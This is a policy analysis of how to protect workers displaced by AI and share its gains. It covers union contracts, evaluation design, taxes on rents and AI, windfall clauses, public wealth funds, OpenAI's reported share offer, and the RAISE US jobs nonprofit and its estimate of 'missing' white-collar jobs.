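Unions can negotiate rules on how an employer uses AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios lets writers use AI if the studio consents, but studios cannot require them to. Studios that give writers AI-generated material must tell them so. The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with Las Vegas casino companies allow new technology but require advance notice when it will affect jobs, training for the new jobs it creates, and severance pay for workers it displaces.

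Such clauses cover few of the people most exposed to AI, since only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union and most office workers do not. German law covers more workers by letting employees elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, which includes a lot of office software. The employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. A council usually can't veto layoffs, but it can negotiate compensation for the workers who lose their jobs.

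Advance notice is a more modest right and would be easier to extend. US federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing, but that is too short for a 15-week course like the one at Per Scholas. Six months' notice would let someone finish the course while still being paid, if the employer allowed time for it, which would reduce one of the largest costs of training. Employers may be more open to this than they would admit in negotiations. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job* (2025) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey which found that many firms that had adopted AI were retraining their workers rather than laying them off.

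A charity could pay for technical experts to advise unions and employee committees, or help employers try longer notice, but it cannot give workers legal rights. There is less evidence for these measures than for training. A trial could offer free expert advice to a random half of the workplaces that apply, then compare layoffs, transfers to other jobs, pay and workload two years later. Employers that volunteer would probably be more cooperative than average, so the results might not apply to companies that resist.

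### How to test for better work

The May post's standard of better work, more stability and more real choices needs specific measures. The share of people who find a job is a poor measure, because someone who used to earn $70,000 and now earns $35,000 counts as a success. An evaluation should report displaced workers' pay as a percentage of what they earned well before the layoff, because almost any job looks like an improvement when compared with unemployment.

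Better work also depends on hourly pay, health insurance, predictable hours and whether people use the skills they learned. Researchers could measure stability by counting the months people have a job over two years and how often their income drops sharply. Surveys can measure satisfaction and purpose, which the May post also mentions. To measure real choices, researchers could count the acceptable job offers people received, or ask whether they could afford to turn one down.

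Evaluators need both surveys and government earnings records. Records are cheap to collect for many years and don't depend on memory, but they miss self-employment and contain little information about job quality. The two sources can also give different results. In the national trial, the survey estimate for staff help was more than twice the estimate from records.

Two years of follow-up is long enough to judge a short course but not a two-year nursing program. Project QUEST looked like a failure after two years. In the trade program, where training took about two years, the gains came later and the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. A reasonable plan would report results after two, five and ten years, and draw most of the later data from government records.

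Trials should compare people offered training with a randomly chosen group that gets good job search help but no place on the course. Training costs more than this help, so it should produce better results. Researchers also need to record what training the comparison group finds elsewhere and make sure most people offered a place take it, or they will repeat the main weakness of the WIA trial. The training pilots at RAISE US, the workforce nonprofit that the Foundation helped start, could use the same design.

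The Foundation can afford this. At Per Scholas's net cost of $4,459 a person, 5,000 training places would cost about $22 million, or 9% of the $250 million commitment. Timing is the harder problem, because governments may have to act before the ten-year results arrive. Early data can help. In the WorkAdvance trial, people's second-year earnings and the typical pay in their occupation or industry together explained about 40% of the variation in their earnings in years four and five. A funder could therefore decide in advance what second-year result would justify expanding a program, and keep following the first participants to see whether the gains last.

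## Ways to finance and share AI's gains

Siddarth and Zaremba's ideas for sharing AI's gains are meant for a future in which many displaced workers can't find another job. Each needs a source of money, which is usually the harder part, and a way to get it to people.

### Taxing capital, rents or spending

The May post suggests studying a shift in taxation from labor toward capital and economic rents. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support taxing rents but are wary of taxing capital in general. They would rather tax consumption, as long as humans do most of it. The May post doesn't mention consumption taxes.

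Their argument depends on the difference between a normal return and rent. Suppose investors will build a data center only if they expect to earn 8% a year. That 8% is the normal return. If the data center earns 20% because its owner has few competitors, the other 12 percentage points are rent. A tax on the rent raises money and investors still build the data center, but a tax on the normal return may stop them from building the next one.

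Taxing normal returns also penalizes people who save for a long time. Someone who invests $100 at 5% a year has $432 after 30 years. With a 30% tax on each year's return, the total is $281, which is 35% less. After one year, the same tax reduces the total by only 1.4%.

Rents are hard to identify in practice. If ten AI startups each have a one-in-ten chance of success, the winner has to earn a great deal to make the original investment worthwhile, and a tax on its profits may take part of the reward for that risk. In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this by letting companies deduct all their investment immediately, but not their interest payments. The government then has to share losses as well as gains. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs about $21 billion above revenue. If all those costs were deductible, a 30% cash-flow tax would have required the government to pay the company about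 $6 billion that year, which few politicians would want to defend.

Even so, Korinek and Lockwood think identifying rents will become more worthwhile as capital's share of income grows. They expect market concentration in AI to produce monopoly profits, and they list other sources of rent in roughly fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can copy.

Taxes on wages, meanwhile, would bring in less however high the rate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI output, reproduces Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that labor taxes can raise:

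maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable labor shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, and less than 10% of GDP when they receive 10%.

A consumption tax reaches AI profits when their owners spend them. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. A constant rate doesn't reduce the reward for saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. By itself, the tax would take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend nearly all they have. In their model, the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. A person who spends $20,000 before tax would pay $5,000 and might get more than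 that back, while someone who spends $1 million would pay $250,000.

Some economists would still tax all capital income, including normal returns. Korinek and Lockwood cite Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who recommended this. A consumption tax also misses wealth that nobody spends. A founder who reinvests nearly everything would pay little tax while owning a growing share of the economy.

Korinek and Lockwood accept this point for a more distant future in which AI systems absorb most resources for their own purposes, and they would then tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are commonly assumed to discount the future. With a different standard assumption about preferences and a fast-growing AI sector, it is about 11%. These results make the 2.5% yearly tax in Altman's American Equity Fund seem less unusual, though Korinek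 and Lockwood would not start with it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that capital moves between countries far more easily than workers do, so taxing it would often require international cooperation.

### Taxes on robots, computing and AI output

Several better-known proposals would tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood judge them mainly by who uses the AI. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes. A yearly tax on factory robots or data center chips discourages productive investment, so they consider it a fallback for now. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, could fall on consumption or on investment. They would charge final consumers and exempt businesses.

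The exemption would avoid taxing companies' productive use of AI, but it would also cover companies that replace workers with AI, which is what worries displaced workers most. A bank that replaced 300 claims clerks with software would owe no tax for doing so, even though a retiree using a chatbot to plan a holiday would be taxed.

There are also arguments for taxing businesses' use of AI. Korinek and Lockwood mention research suggesting that taxes on labor-replacing technology could push companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. This works only while labor still has substantial value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models an economy in which taxing AI becomes the best policy once office workers start to consider manual jobs. Researchers can look for that condition in data on job changes, which makes it more useful than a general claim that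 robots should be taxed.

Another problem is defining what to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes long-standing doubts about whether governments could define and administer robot taxes. For example, spreadsheets and dishwashers both replace labor, but few people would call either a robot. Tokens are easier to count, but a company could switch to a model that uses fewer, longer tokens for the same work. *Position* recommends more research on token taxes and outlines a three-stage audit process to enforce them.

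According to the Brookings Institution's page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis. The paper's preference for taxing consumers rather than computing hardware would suit AI companies, but it follows from a long-established principle in tax economics.

### Windfall clauses and who would enforce them

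Governments can require companies by law to share windfall profits, as Britain did in 2022 with an extra tax on oil and gas profits after energy prices soared. A tax introduced after companies have invested cannot undo those investments, but it can make investors fear more such taxes.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would sign a binding promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any profits that reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so if a clause took 20% of profits above 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion. On a profit of $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion.

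Signing early costs a company little because it considers such profits unlikely, and it can improve the company's reputation with the public and its staff. The high threshold is also a serious limitation, because AI could displace millions of workers without any company earning a trillion dollars, especially if competition kept profits low and customers got most of the benefit through cheaper services.

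Enforcement would depend on the contract, which must give someone, such as a trust that would receive the money, the right to sue and to inspect the company's accounts. Otherwise, the company could keep its reported profits low by moving them to an affiliate or spending everything on more computers. The company and the recipient could also agree to change the deal.

In OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit's board gave up its claim on profits above the investors' cap, and only two state attorneys general had much power to stop it. A stronger clause would give several independent recipients the right to sue and require all of them, or a court, to approve any change to it.

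### How Norway and Alaska turned oil into public wealth

The May post's two models for a public wealth fund both invest oil money for the long term, but they use the returns differently.

| | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Alaska Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The state's net income from oil and gas, including taxes, its own fields and dividends from the oil company Equinor | At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income |
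| Management | The central bank, under rules set by parliament and the finance ministry | A state corporation with six trustees appointed by the governor |
| Size | About $2 trillion at the end of 2025 | More than $80 billion in mid-2025 |
| Spending rule | About 3% of the fund a year over time | Up to 5% a year of its average value over five years |
| Use of the money | The national budget | The state budget and dividends |
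| Cash paid to each resident | None | $1,000 in 2025 |

Norway's fund is worth more than $350,000 per resident. Residents benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than checks. The fund invests only outside Norway, in bonds, property and thousands of companies, so its value no longer depends mainly on oil. The 3% spending guideline matches the fund's expected return after inflation, which should let the fund last indefinitely.

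Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982 to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children. The state constitution protects the principal of the fund that pays for the dividend, but not the dividend itself. In 2016, with oil revenue low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Politicians have since set the amount in each year's budget, often far below what the formula still in state law would provide. A dividend that people can see in their bank accounts attracts strong public support, but lawmakers still have to weigh it against spending on schools and roads.

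Alaska also provides the best evidence on whether a permanent dividend makes people stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states whose job markets had resembled its own before 1982. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spending the dividend created enough local jobs to offset this.

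The OpenResearch cash study could not detect such jobs. But Alaska's dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, compared with $12,000 in that study, so it is weak evidence about payments large enough to live on. The Alaska evidence also comes from a single state with an unusual economy.

### Why AI profits are harder to share than oil

Most of Alaska's oil lies under state land, and Norway's lies under a seabed whose resources belong to the state, so neither government had to take the oil from anyone. Companies pay for permission to extract it. AI companies' shares, in contrast, belong to investors, founders and employees, so the public must tax the profits, buy shares or persuade the owners to donate them.

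Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and still attracts investment, because oil fields cannot move to another country. AI companies can move some of their research, patents and profits, though their data centers and customers are less mobile. No government should therefore expect to tax AI at Norway's rate on its own.

According to Prospect's summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI companies because they built their products from the collective cultural work of creators in the US and around the world. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of payment, but it doesn't clearly justify a dividend for US residents, since much of the text and art came from other countries and some Americans contributed far more than others.

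Another difference is that Norway saved a surplus, while the US government borrows heavily. If it bought AI shares with borrowed money, taxpayers would owe the interest even if the shares collapsed. Donated shares would avoid this debt, but a fund holding only AI companies would still be much riskier than Norway's. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that earlier investment booms, in canals, railways and the internet, often ended in sharp market falls. Eight large technology companies with significant AI activities already make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 stock index.

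Korinek and Lockwood see a benefit in the same concentration. Shares in AI companies would act as insurance, because they would probably gain most if AI replaced labor and wage taxes shrank. If AI disappointed, the shares would be worth little, but people would still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI displaced many workers while competition kept AI companies from earning much.

### A contribution rate that adjusts itself

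A shareholding's value changes with the company's fortunes, but most tax rates stay the same until legislators change them. The May post suggests rules that adjust automatically.

In a hypothetical scheme, large AI companies pay 1% of their profits into a public fund, plus half a percentage point for each point that the labor share of national income falls below 52%. If the labor share is 49.6%, the 2.4-point gap adds 1.2 points, raising the contribution rate to 2.2%. A company with $50 billion in profit would then owe $1.1 billion instead of $500 million.

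The rule is simple, but the labor share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A war that doubled the price of oil would raise energy companies' profits, reduce the labor share and increase what AI companies owe. The labor share could also stay high while AI's gains went to very few people. If AI companies paid a few thousand engineers hundreds of millions of dollars each, most of that would count as workers' pay in national statistics. The contribution rate might then stay near 1% even as ordinary wages stagnated.

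Unemployment would be a worse indicator to tie a tax to, because companies' taxes would then rise in every recession, just as their sales were falling.

Revisions to the labor share would also cause disputes. If statisticians later raised it from 49.6% to 50%, the correct rate would fall from 2.2% to 2%. On $1 trillion in combined profits, the companies would want $2 billion back.

A better rule might use a three-year average, limit how much the rate could change each year and require a second sign of concentrated gains, such as unusually high AI profits. Alaska's fund bases its annual withdrawal on a five-year average, which protects the budget from market swings. But averaging would delay help if AI displaced workers quickly. A government could use a fast indicator for emergency payments and a slow one for taxes, and borrow to cover the difference.

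### Cash, shares, services, jobs, computing or data

Cash is the easiest benefit to use. A laid-off worker can spend it on rent, a course or a move to another city, and the government doesn't have to guess which one they need. But politicians can easily cut cash payments, as they have in Alaska, and a yearly payment gives people no say in the companies that produce the wealth.

Shares can provide income and ownership. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "universal basic capital", in which everyone holds a stake in AI companies. Anthropic has proposed similar accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

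The main design question is whether people can sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold them cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A ban on selling prevents this but leaves displaced workers with shares they can't use to pay the mortgage. Annual dividends from shares held in a common fund would avoid both problems, provided the companies pay dividends or the fund can sell some of its holdings.

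Governments can also share the gains by funding public services, as Norway does. This approach would suit a country where people's biggest worry about losing a job is losing their health insurance. A government can often provide health care or education to everyone for less than people would pay individually, but those services don't replace a paycheck. They also take years to build, so they are a poor response to sudden layoffs.

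Guaranteed jobs appeal to people who value work for more than its pay. In 2020, the public employment service in Lower Austria began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the town of Gramatneusiedl. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the program improved participants' incomes and well-being and nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the town. But the program was small and served only the long-term unemployed. A country that guaranteed jobs to millions of displaced accountants and programmers would need to find useful work for all of them. Korinek and Lockwood cite research suggesting that governments should require work in return for payments only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work.

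Most people would probably sell a share of computing power for cash, so Altman's idea of giving out shares makes more sense for groups that would use the computing power themselves, such as a university or a small company that can't afford the best models.

Rights over data would give people some control over how AI companies use what they write and make, but not much income. A tenth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, divided among all US residents, would have been less than $4 each. These rights may be more useful for bargaining. An association of illustrators, for example, might use them to negotiate payment and limits on the use of its members' work.

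Cash is the best of these options for someone who has just lost a job, and public health coverage would come next in the United States. Shares in a fund are better suited to the longer-term problem of workers receiving a smaller portion of national income, since a fund needs time to grow before its payments are large enough to help.

### OpenAI's reported offer of 5% of its shares

By summer 2026, politicians in Washington were debating public ownership of AI companies. In June, Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require companies with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year to make a one-time transfer of half their shares, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, which would pay 5% a year to the public. Sanders's office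 valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reported.

President Trump was also interested, but in voluntary contributions. In the June talks, officials discussed having AI companies give shares to the government, which might use the returns to pay dividends to households, according to a NOTUS report summarized by Fortune (2026). Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

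On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its $42.6 billion estimate on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other leading AI developers would also give 5%. The Decoder notes that the fund was modeled on Alaska's. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary".

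Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but each person would receive very little. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. A fund of that size that paid out 4% a year would distribute $2 billion annually, or about $6 per US resident. If companies together worth $10 trillion each gave 5%, the annual payment would be about $60. Paying each resident $1,000 a year at the same payout rate would require a fund of about $8.6 trillion.

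OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends at first, so the fund would have to sell shares every year to raise even the $6. This problem is worse in Sanders's bill, which forbids the fund to sell its shares but doesn't explain how the fund would pay 5% a year, as Axios points out.

If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, the donation would also shrink the Foundation's stake. Every existing owner's percentage would fall by a twentieth, so the Foundation's 26% would become 24.7%. At the $852 billion valuation, the Foundation would give up about $11 billion, or 44 times its commitment to the Economic Futures program. It would still appoint the company's directors, but someone would have to decide what votes the government's shares carried.

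Critics object most to the conflict of interest. When the offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if it delayed a profitable but dangerous model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) argues that even a small stake would give Washington a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, warns that government ownership could protect established companies from competitors. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

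Supporters of government stakes in companies can point to Intel. The US government converted grants to the chipmaker into a 9.9% stake in August 2025, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%. This shows that the government can make money on a stake, but not that households will receive any of it. The government would have less of a conflict of interest between owning AI companies and regulating them if independent trustees ran the fund and it held nonvoting shares alongside many other investments. Norway's fund also owns shares in AI companies, but the Norwegian government has less of a conflict because it doesn't decide whether OpenAI can release a model.

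An agreement would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service wrote in late August that, as of July, nobody had publicly released details of the stakes Trump had discussed. It also noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

### What a foundation can try without a new law

Only Congress can impose a federal tax on AI profits, a national consumption tax or a compulsory transfer of shares. The Foundation can pay for research on these policies and help draft them, within the legal limits on lobbying by charities. It can also work with states, which can levy many taxes of their own and create funds without Congress, as Alaska did.

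The ways of distributing money are easier to test. A trial could give 1,000 people a fixed $1,000 a year, another 1,000 people a payment that rises and falls with AI companies' share prices, and a third 1,000 people $1,000 a year in shares they can't sell for five years. Five years of payments would total $15 million, or 6% of the $250 million commitment, before research costs. The trial would show whether people can plan around an uncertain dividend and whether owning shares changes how they save. Alaska's history is better evidence on whether a legislature would leave the fund alone after a bad budget year, which the trial would not test.

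A windfall clause needs no legislation. OpenAI could sign one now, and the Foundation appoints the directors who would make that decision. The Foundation could also bind itself, for instance by promising to put 5% of its holdings into an independently run public fund. That would be about $8.4 billion of its reported $167 billion in shares and rights to shares. The money would arrive slowly, as the Foundation sold shares or the warrant paid out, but the public would have a claim that did not depend on the Foundation's yearly grant decisions.

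## RAISE US, June 2026

Four weeks after announcing its jobs program, the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a new nonprofit with some of the same aims. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched the group on June 25, 2026. Raimondo is its chief executive. RAISE US works with states and employers to help people move into new jobs as AI changes or eliminates their old ones.

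RAISE US's work overlaps with the worker support that Siddarth and Zaremba described in May, including wage-loss insurance, but has much less to do with sharing AI's gains. Raimondo told Chalfant (2026), in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, that the group was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate". Speaking mainly for herself, she added that government ownership of companies made her "queasy". She and her colleagues don't favor a universal basic income, because they think work gives people more than wages.

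### The money and who gave it

RAISE US started with more than $500 million and wants to raise $1 billion in multiyear commitments. By October 29 the total had passed $735 million, with new money from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*).

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) names 30 backers. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are the anchor partners, and Bank of America is the main corporate sponsor of a planned apprenticeship program in advanced manufacturing. The others include General Motors, UPS and charitable funders such as Arnold Ventures.

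The $735 million is a lot of money for a new nonprofit but not for a national training system. At Per Scholas's net cost of $4,459 a person, it would train about 165,000 people if RAISE US spent all of it on courses. Governments in the United States already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance. RAISE US hopes to influence that spending by testing programs that governments could later adopt.

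### How much the OpenAI Foundation gave

The donor is the OpenAI Foundation, as the launch statement shows, but press reports differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, and Constantin's *RAISE US* (2026) list OpenAI among the funders. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the OpenAI Foundation but counts it among the "companies". In the launch statement, Altman writes that "the OpenAI Foundation is proud to support RAISE US' work", but he signs as chief executive of OpenAI, which may have added to the confusion. There is no sign of a separate gift from the company.

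The size of the Foundation's gift is unknown, because RAISE US does not disclose individual donations. If the 30 backers had given equal shares of the first $500 million, each would have given about $17 million, or 7% of the Foundation's $250 million commitment. As an anchor partner, the Foundation probably gave more than that.

It is also unknown whether the gift counts toward the $250 million. The subject and timing fit, and Siddarth and Zaremba had said they would work partly through partnerships with other institutions. But Altman did not mention the Economic Futures program in his statement, and the Foundation could have used other money from its $1 billion plan. If the gift counts, less remains for the Foundation's own pilots and for its work on sharing AI's gains. The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should list any grant it paid to RAISE US that year, but with the usual extension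 it may not file until November 2027.

### What the states have announced

RAISE US chose to begin with states because they control most community colleges and job training, as well as their own business taxes. Its first four partners are Arkansas and Utah, which have Republican governors, and Connecticut and Maryland, which have Democratic ones. The pilots will use most of the group's budget, and about 15 staff members and consultants will oversee them.

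| State | Project | Intended participants | What they would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Arkansas LAUNCH, a career guidance platform that uses AI | Students and job seekers | Personalized learning and routes into jobs linked to employers |
| Maryland | Expansion of the state's service year into healthcare and education | Recent high school graduates | A year of paid work experience |
| Maryland | Startup accelerator | Displaced workers | Help starting a business |
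| Maryland | Competitive fund for new ways to help people change careers | Not specified | Money to try them |
| Connecticut | No specific project named at launch | Not specified | Not specified |
| Utah | No specific project named at launch | Not specified | Not specified |

Maryland has the most detailed plan, but *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US*, from the governor's office, gives no number of places, application dates or amounts of money. A laid-off bookkeeper in Baltimore could not tell from the announcement whether she would qualify for the accelerator or what the accelerator would pay for. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, promised "practical next steps" on skills and family support. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, spoke of bringing government, employers and educators together.

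RAISE US also plans to test wage insurance, AI career coaching and short courses that lead to a credential, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). It has not announced which state will try wage insurance first, or how much of a worker's lost pay the insurance would cover. Such details matter. In Canada's trial, a 26-week deadline for finding a job excluded most people.

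None of the state projects has a named participating employer. Separately, RAISE US is designing pilots with large companies to retrain their staff for other roles or connect displaced workers with new employers. It asks companies in its coalition to help design these pilots and to publicly support helping workers change jobs. Those duties do not include limiting layoffs or giving workers early notice of automation.

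RAISE US promises to judge its work by whether people "land and keep good jobs", and its training programs by employment, earnings and advancement. It also wants states to pay training providers for results rather than enrollment. These measures are sensible, but at its launch RAISE US did not define a good job, say how long it would follow participants, or promise comparison groups for the state projects.

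The wage insurance trials are more promising in this respect because RAISE US plans to run them with academic researchers. Its advisers include the economists David Autor and Raj Chetty, who have studied how workers fare after economic shocks and how people's incomes change over their lives. A career platform is harder to test because anyone in the state may be able to use it. Arkansas could open it first in randomly chosen counties and compare earnings there with earnings elsewhere.

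By December, RAISE US had expanded its funding and partnerships more than its services to workers. It began a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to spread successful policies among states. The association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership* says the partners will present findings at the governors' meeting on February 18–20, 2027. More than 20 new governors will take office that year, so the meeting could be a good chance to influence state budgets. But a pilot that started after June 2026 will have little data by February on whether people kept their jobs.

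In late October, RAISE US brought more than 50 leaders from technology, labor, education and government to Brown University. It had said in June that more states would join "in the months ahead", but by early December it had not publicly announced a fifth state or published a count of people helped.

### Incentives to keep workers

Raimondo and Holcomb want to give employers more reason to retrain people than to lay them off. ABC News reported that RAISE US was exploring changes to corporate taxes, among other incentives. Since the group is staying out of the national tax debate, the changes would probably be to state taxes. The group has not published a tax rate or a draft law.

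The simplest version would be a tax credit for each worker an employer retrains and moves to another role, similar to an idea in OpenAI's April paper. But some employers would have kept those workers without the credit. Suppose a state pays $5,000 per worker and employers claim the credit for 1,000 people, 700 of whom they would have kept anyway. The state would spend $5 million to save 300 jobs, or about $16,700 per job.

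Microsoft, for example, already trains its entry-level lawyers in several parts of the company and teaches them to use AI, so that it can move them as the work changes. Brad Smith, its president, told the New York Times that this could work for "almost any job we have". If so, a credit might pay Microsoft for something it already considers worthwhile. It might be better to pay only employers that also keep their total staff above an agreed level, though that would penalize companies whose sales had fallen for other reasons.

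RAISE US also plans to test short-time compensation, which many states already offer. An employer that needs 20% less work cuts everyone's hours by 20% instead of laying off a fifth of its staff, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. A worker who earned $1,000 a week would receive $800 in wages. If the full unemployment benefit were $450, the state would add 20% of it, or $90, for a total of $890.

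Short-time compensation works well in a recession because employers keep experienced staff until customers return. It is less suited to AI because work that software has taken over may never come back. But six months at four days a week would give people a free day each week for training while they still had a salary and, usually, health insurance. A useful trial would compare short-time compensation alone with a version that also pays for a course on the fifth day.

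### The report on 1.5 million "missing" jobs

In November, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would have produced. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present and compared it with actual employment. The actual number of jobs is about 31.9 million, 4.5% below the trend figure of about 33.4 million.

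The number of white-collar jobs has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place".

An employer can shrink this way without dismissing anyone. If a company with 1,000 employees loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces only 70% of those who leave, it will have about 913 employees after three years. The 87 lost jobs lead to no unemployment claims over layoffs. The losses fall mainly on people who would have applied for those jobs, such as graduates and workers hoping to leave a bad employer.

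Entry-level job postings fit this explanation. In the year to June 2026, their share of all postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which years' growth is extended. Gad Levanon is chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which also produced the November figure. Earlier in the year, his *Three Million Missing Jobs* put the gap at twice that figure by extending the growth of 2015–2019. White-collar employment grew by a steady 1.9% a year in that shorter period, whereas the longer one includes the deep recession of 2008–2009. Starting from 30 million jobs at the end of 2019, growth of 1.9% a year leads to about 33.9 million after six and a half years, while 1.2% leads to 32.4 million.

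The two estimates probably also cover different jobs. Levanon's 3 million was about 8% of the expected number of jobs, which implies a total of around 37.5 million, 4 million more than in the November report. The 1.5 million figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of a real slowdown, not a count of people who lost work. Many of those who missed out on office jobs are probably working elsewhere, perhaps for less money.

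Showing that AI caused the gap is harder. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak of employment in these industries in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Very few employers could have reorganized around such tools by then, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since made it worse.

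Levanon's best argument for AI as a cause is that the gap kept widening after the pandemic's effects should have faded. By early 2026 it was about 8% in finance and insurance, in professional and business services, and in the information industry, while output in these sectors continued to grow. Heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic cannot explain much of the gap, because the information industry accounts for less than a tenth of his 3 million. But growing output with fewer workers shows only that productivity rose, which better ordinary software or moving work abroad could also cause.

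Remote work is another possible cause. Researchers at the University of Warwick and elsewhere found that the occupations most exposed to AI are often those that moved furthest toward remote and hybrid work. When they examined both factors together, remote work still predicted a fall in the share of junior hiring, but the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared (*New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*). One reason may be that managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. The two kinds of exposure overlap so much that they are difficult to separate with confidence, but the result is a good reason not to blame AI for all 1.5 million jobs.

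### What slow hiring means for programs built around layoffs

Unemployment insurance, wage-loss insurance, short-time compensation and tax credits for retraining existing staff do not help people who were never hired. If most of the damage comes from slower hiring, whatever its cause, these programs will miss many of the people affected.

Incentives to keep existing workers could make it harder for newcomers to get hired. A bank that moves 50 claims clerks into its fraud department, instead of laying them off, may then have no openings there for graduates. That could still be the right choice, since a clerk with 20 years at the bank may have more to lose than a graduate. But an evaluation that counts only the layoffs avoided would record 50 successes and miss the lost openings for graduates. RAISE US should therefore ask participating employers for their entry-level hiring and total employment,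 as well as the number of workers they redeployed.

Some of its other projects are better suited to a period of slow hiring. Apprenticeships and Maryland's service year give people a first job and a work record, which helps with a later job search and can help them qualify for unemployment insurance. Their value depends on which jobs are available afterward. A service year could lead to a career if hospitals have permanent jobs for people who finish it, but it may only delay the problem by a year if participants go back to applying for scarce office jobs.

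Governments could also create jobs directly. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that full employment should come before cash payments to people who lose work. Irwin and Brown write that Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs would help people who were never hired as well as those who were laid off, but they would cost far more than RAISE US has and probably require new taxes.

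### Objections to industry funding

Critics can object that companies selling or adopting AI are paying for the study of its harms. Workday and IBM, which both back RAISE US, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts. Axios notes that Amazon and other companies have spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up warehouse automation. Retraining can help a company's reputation even when few workers benefit, and the record of federal programs gives little reason to assume that many will.

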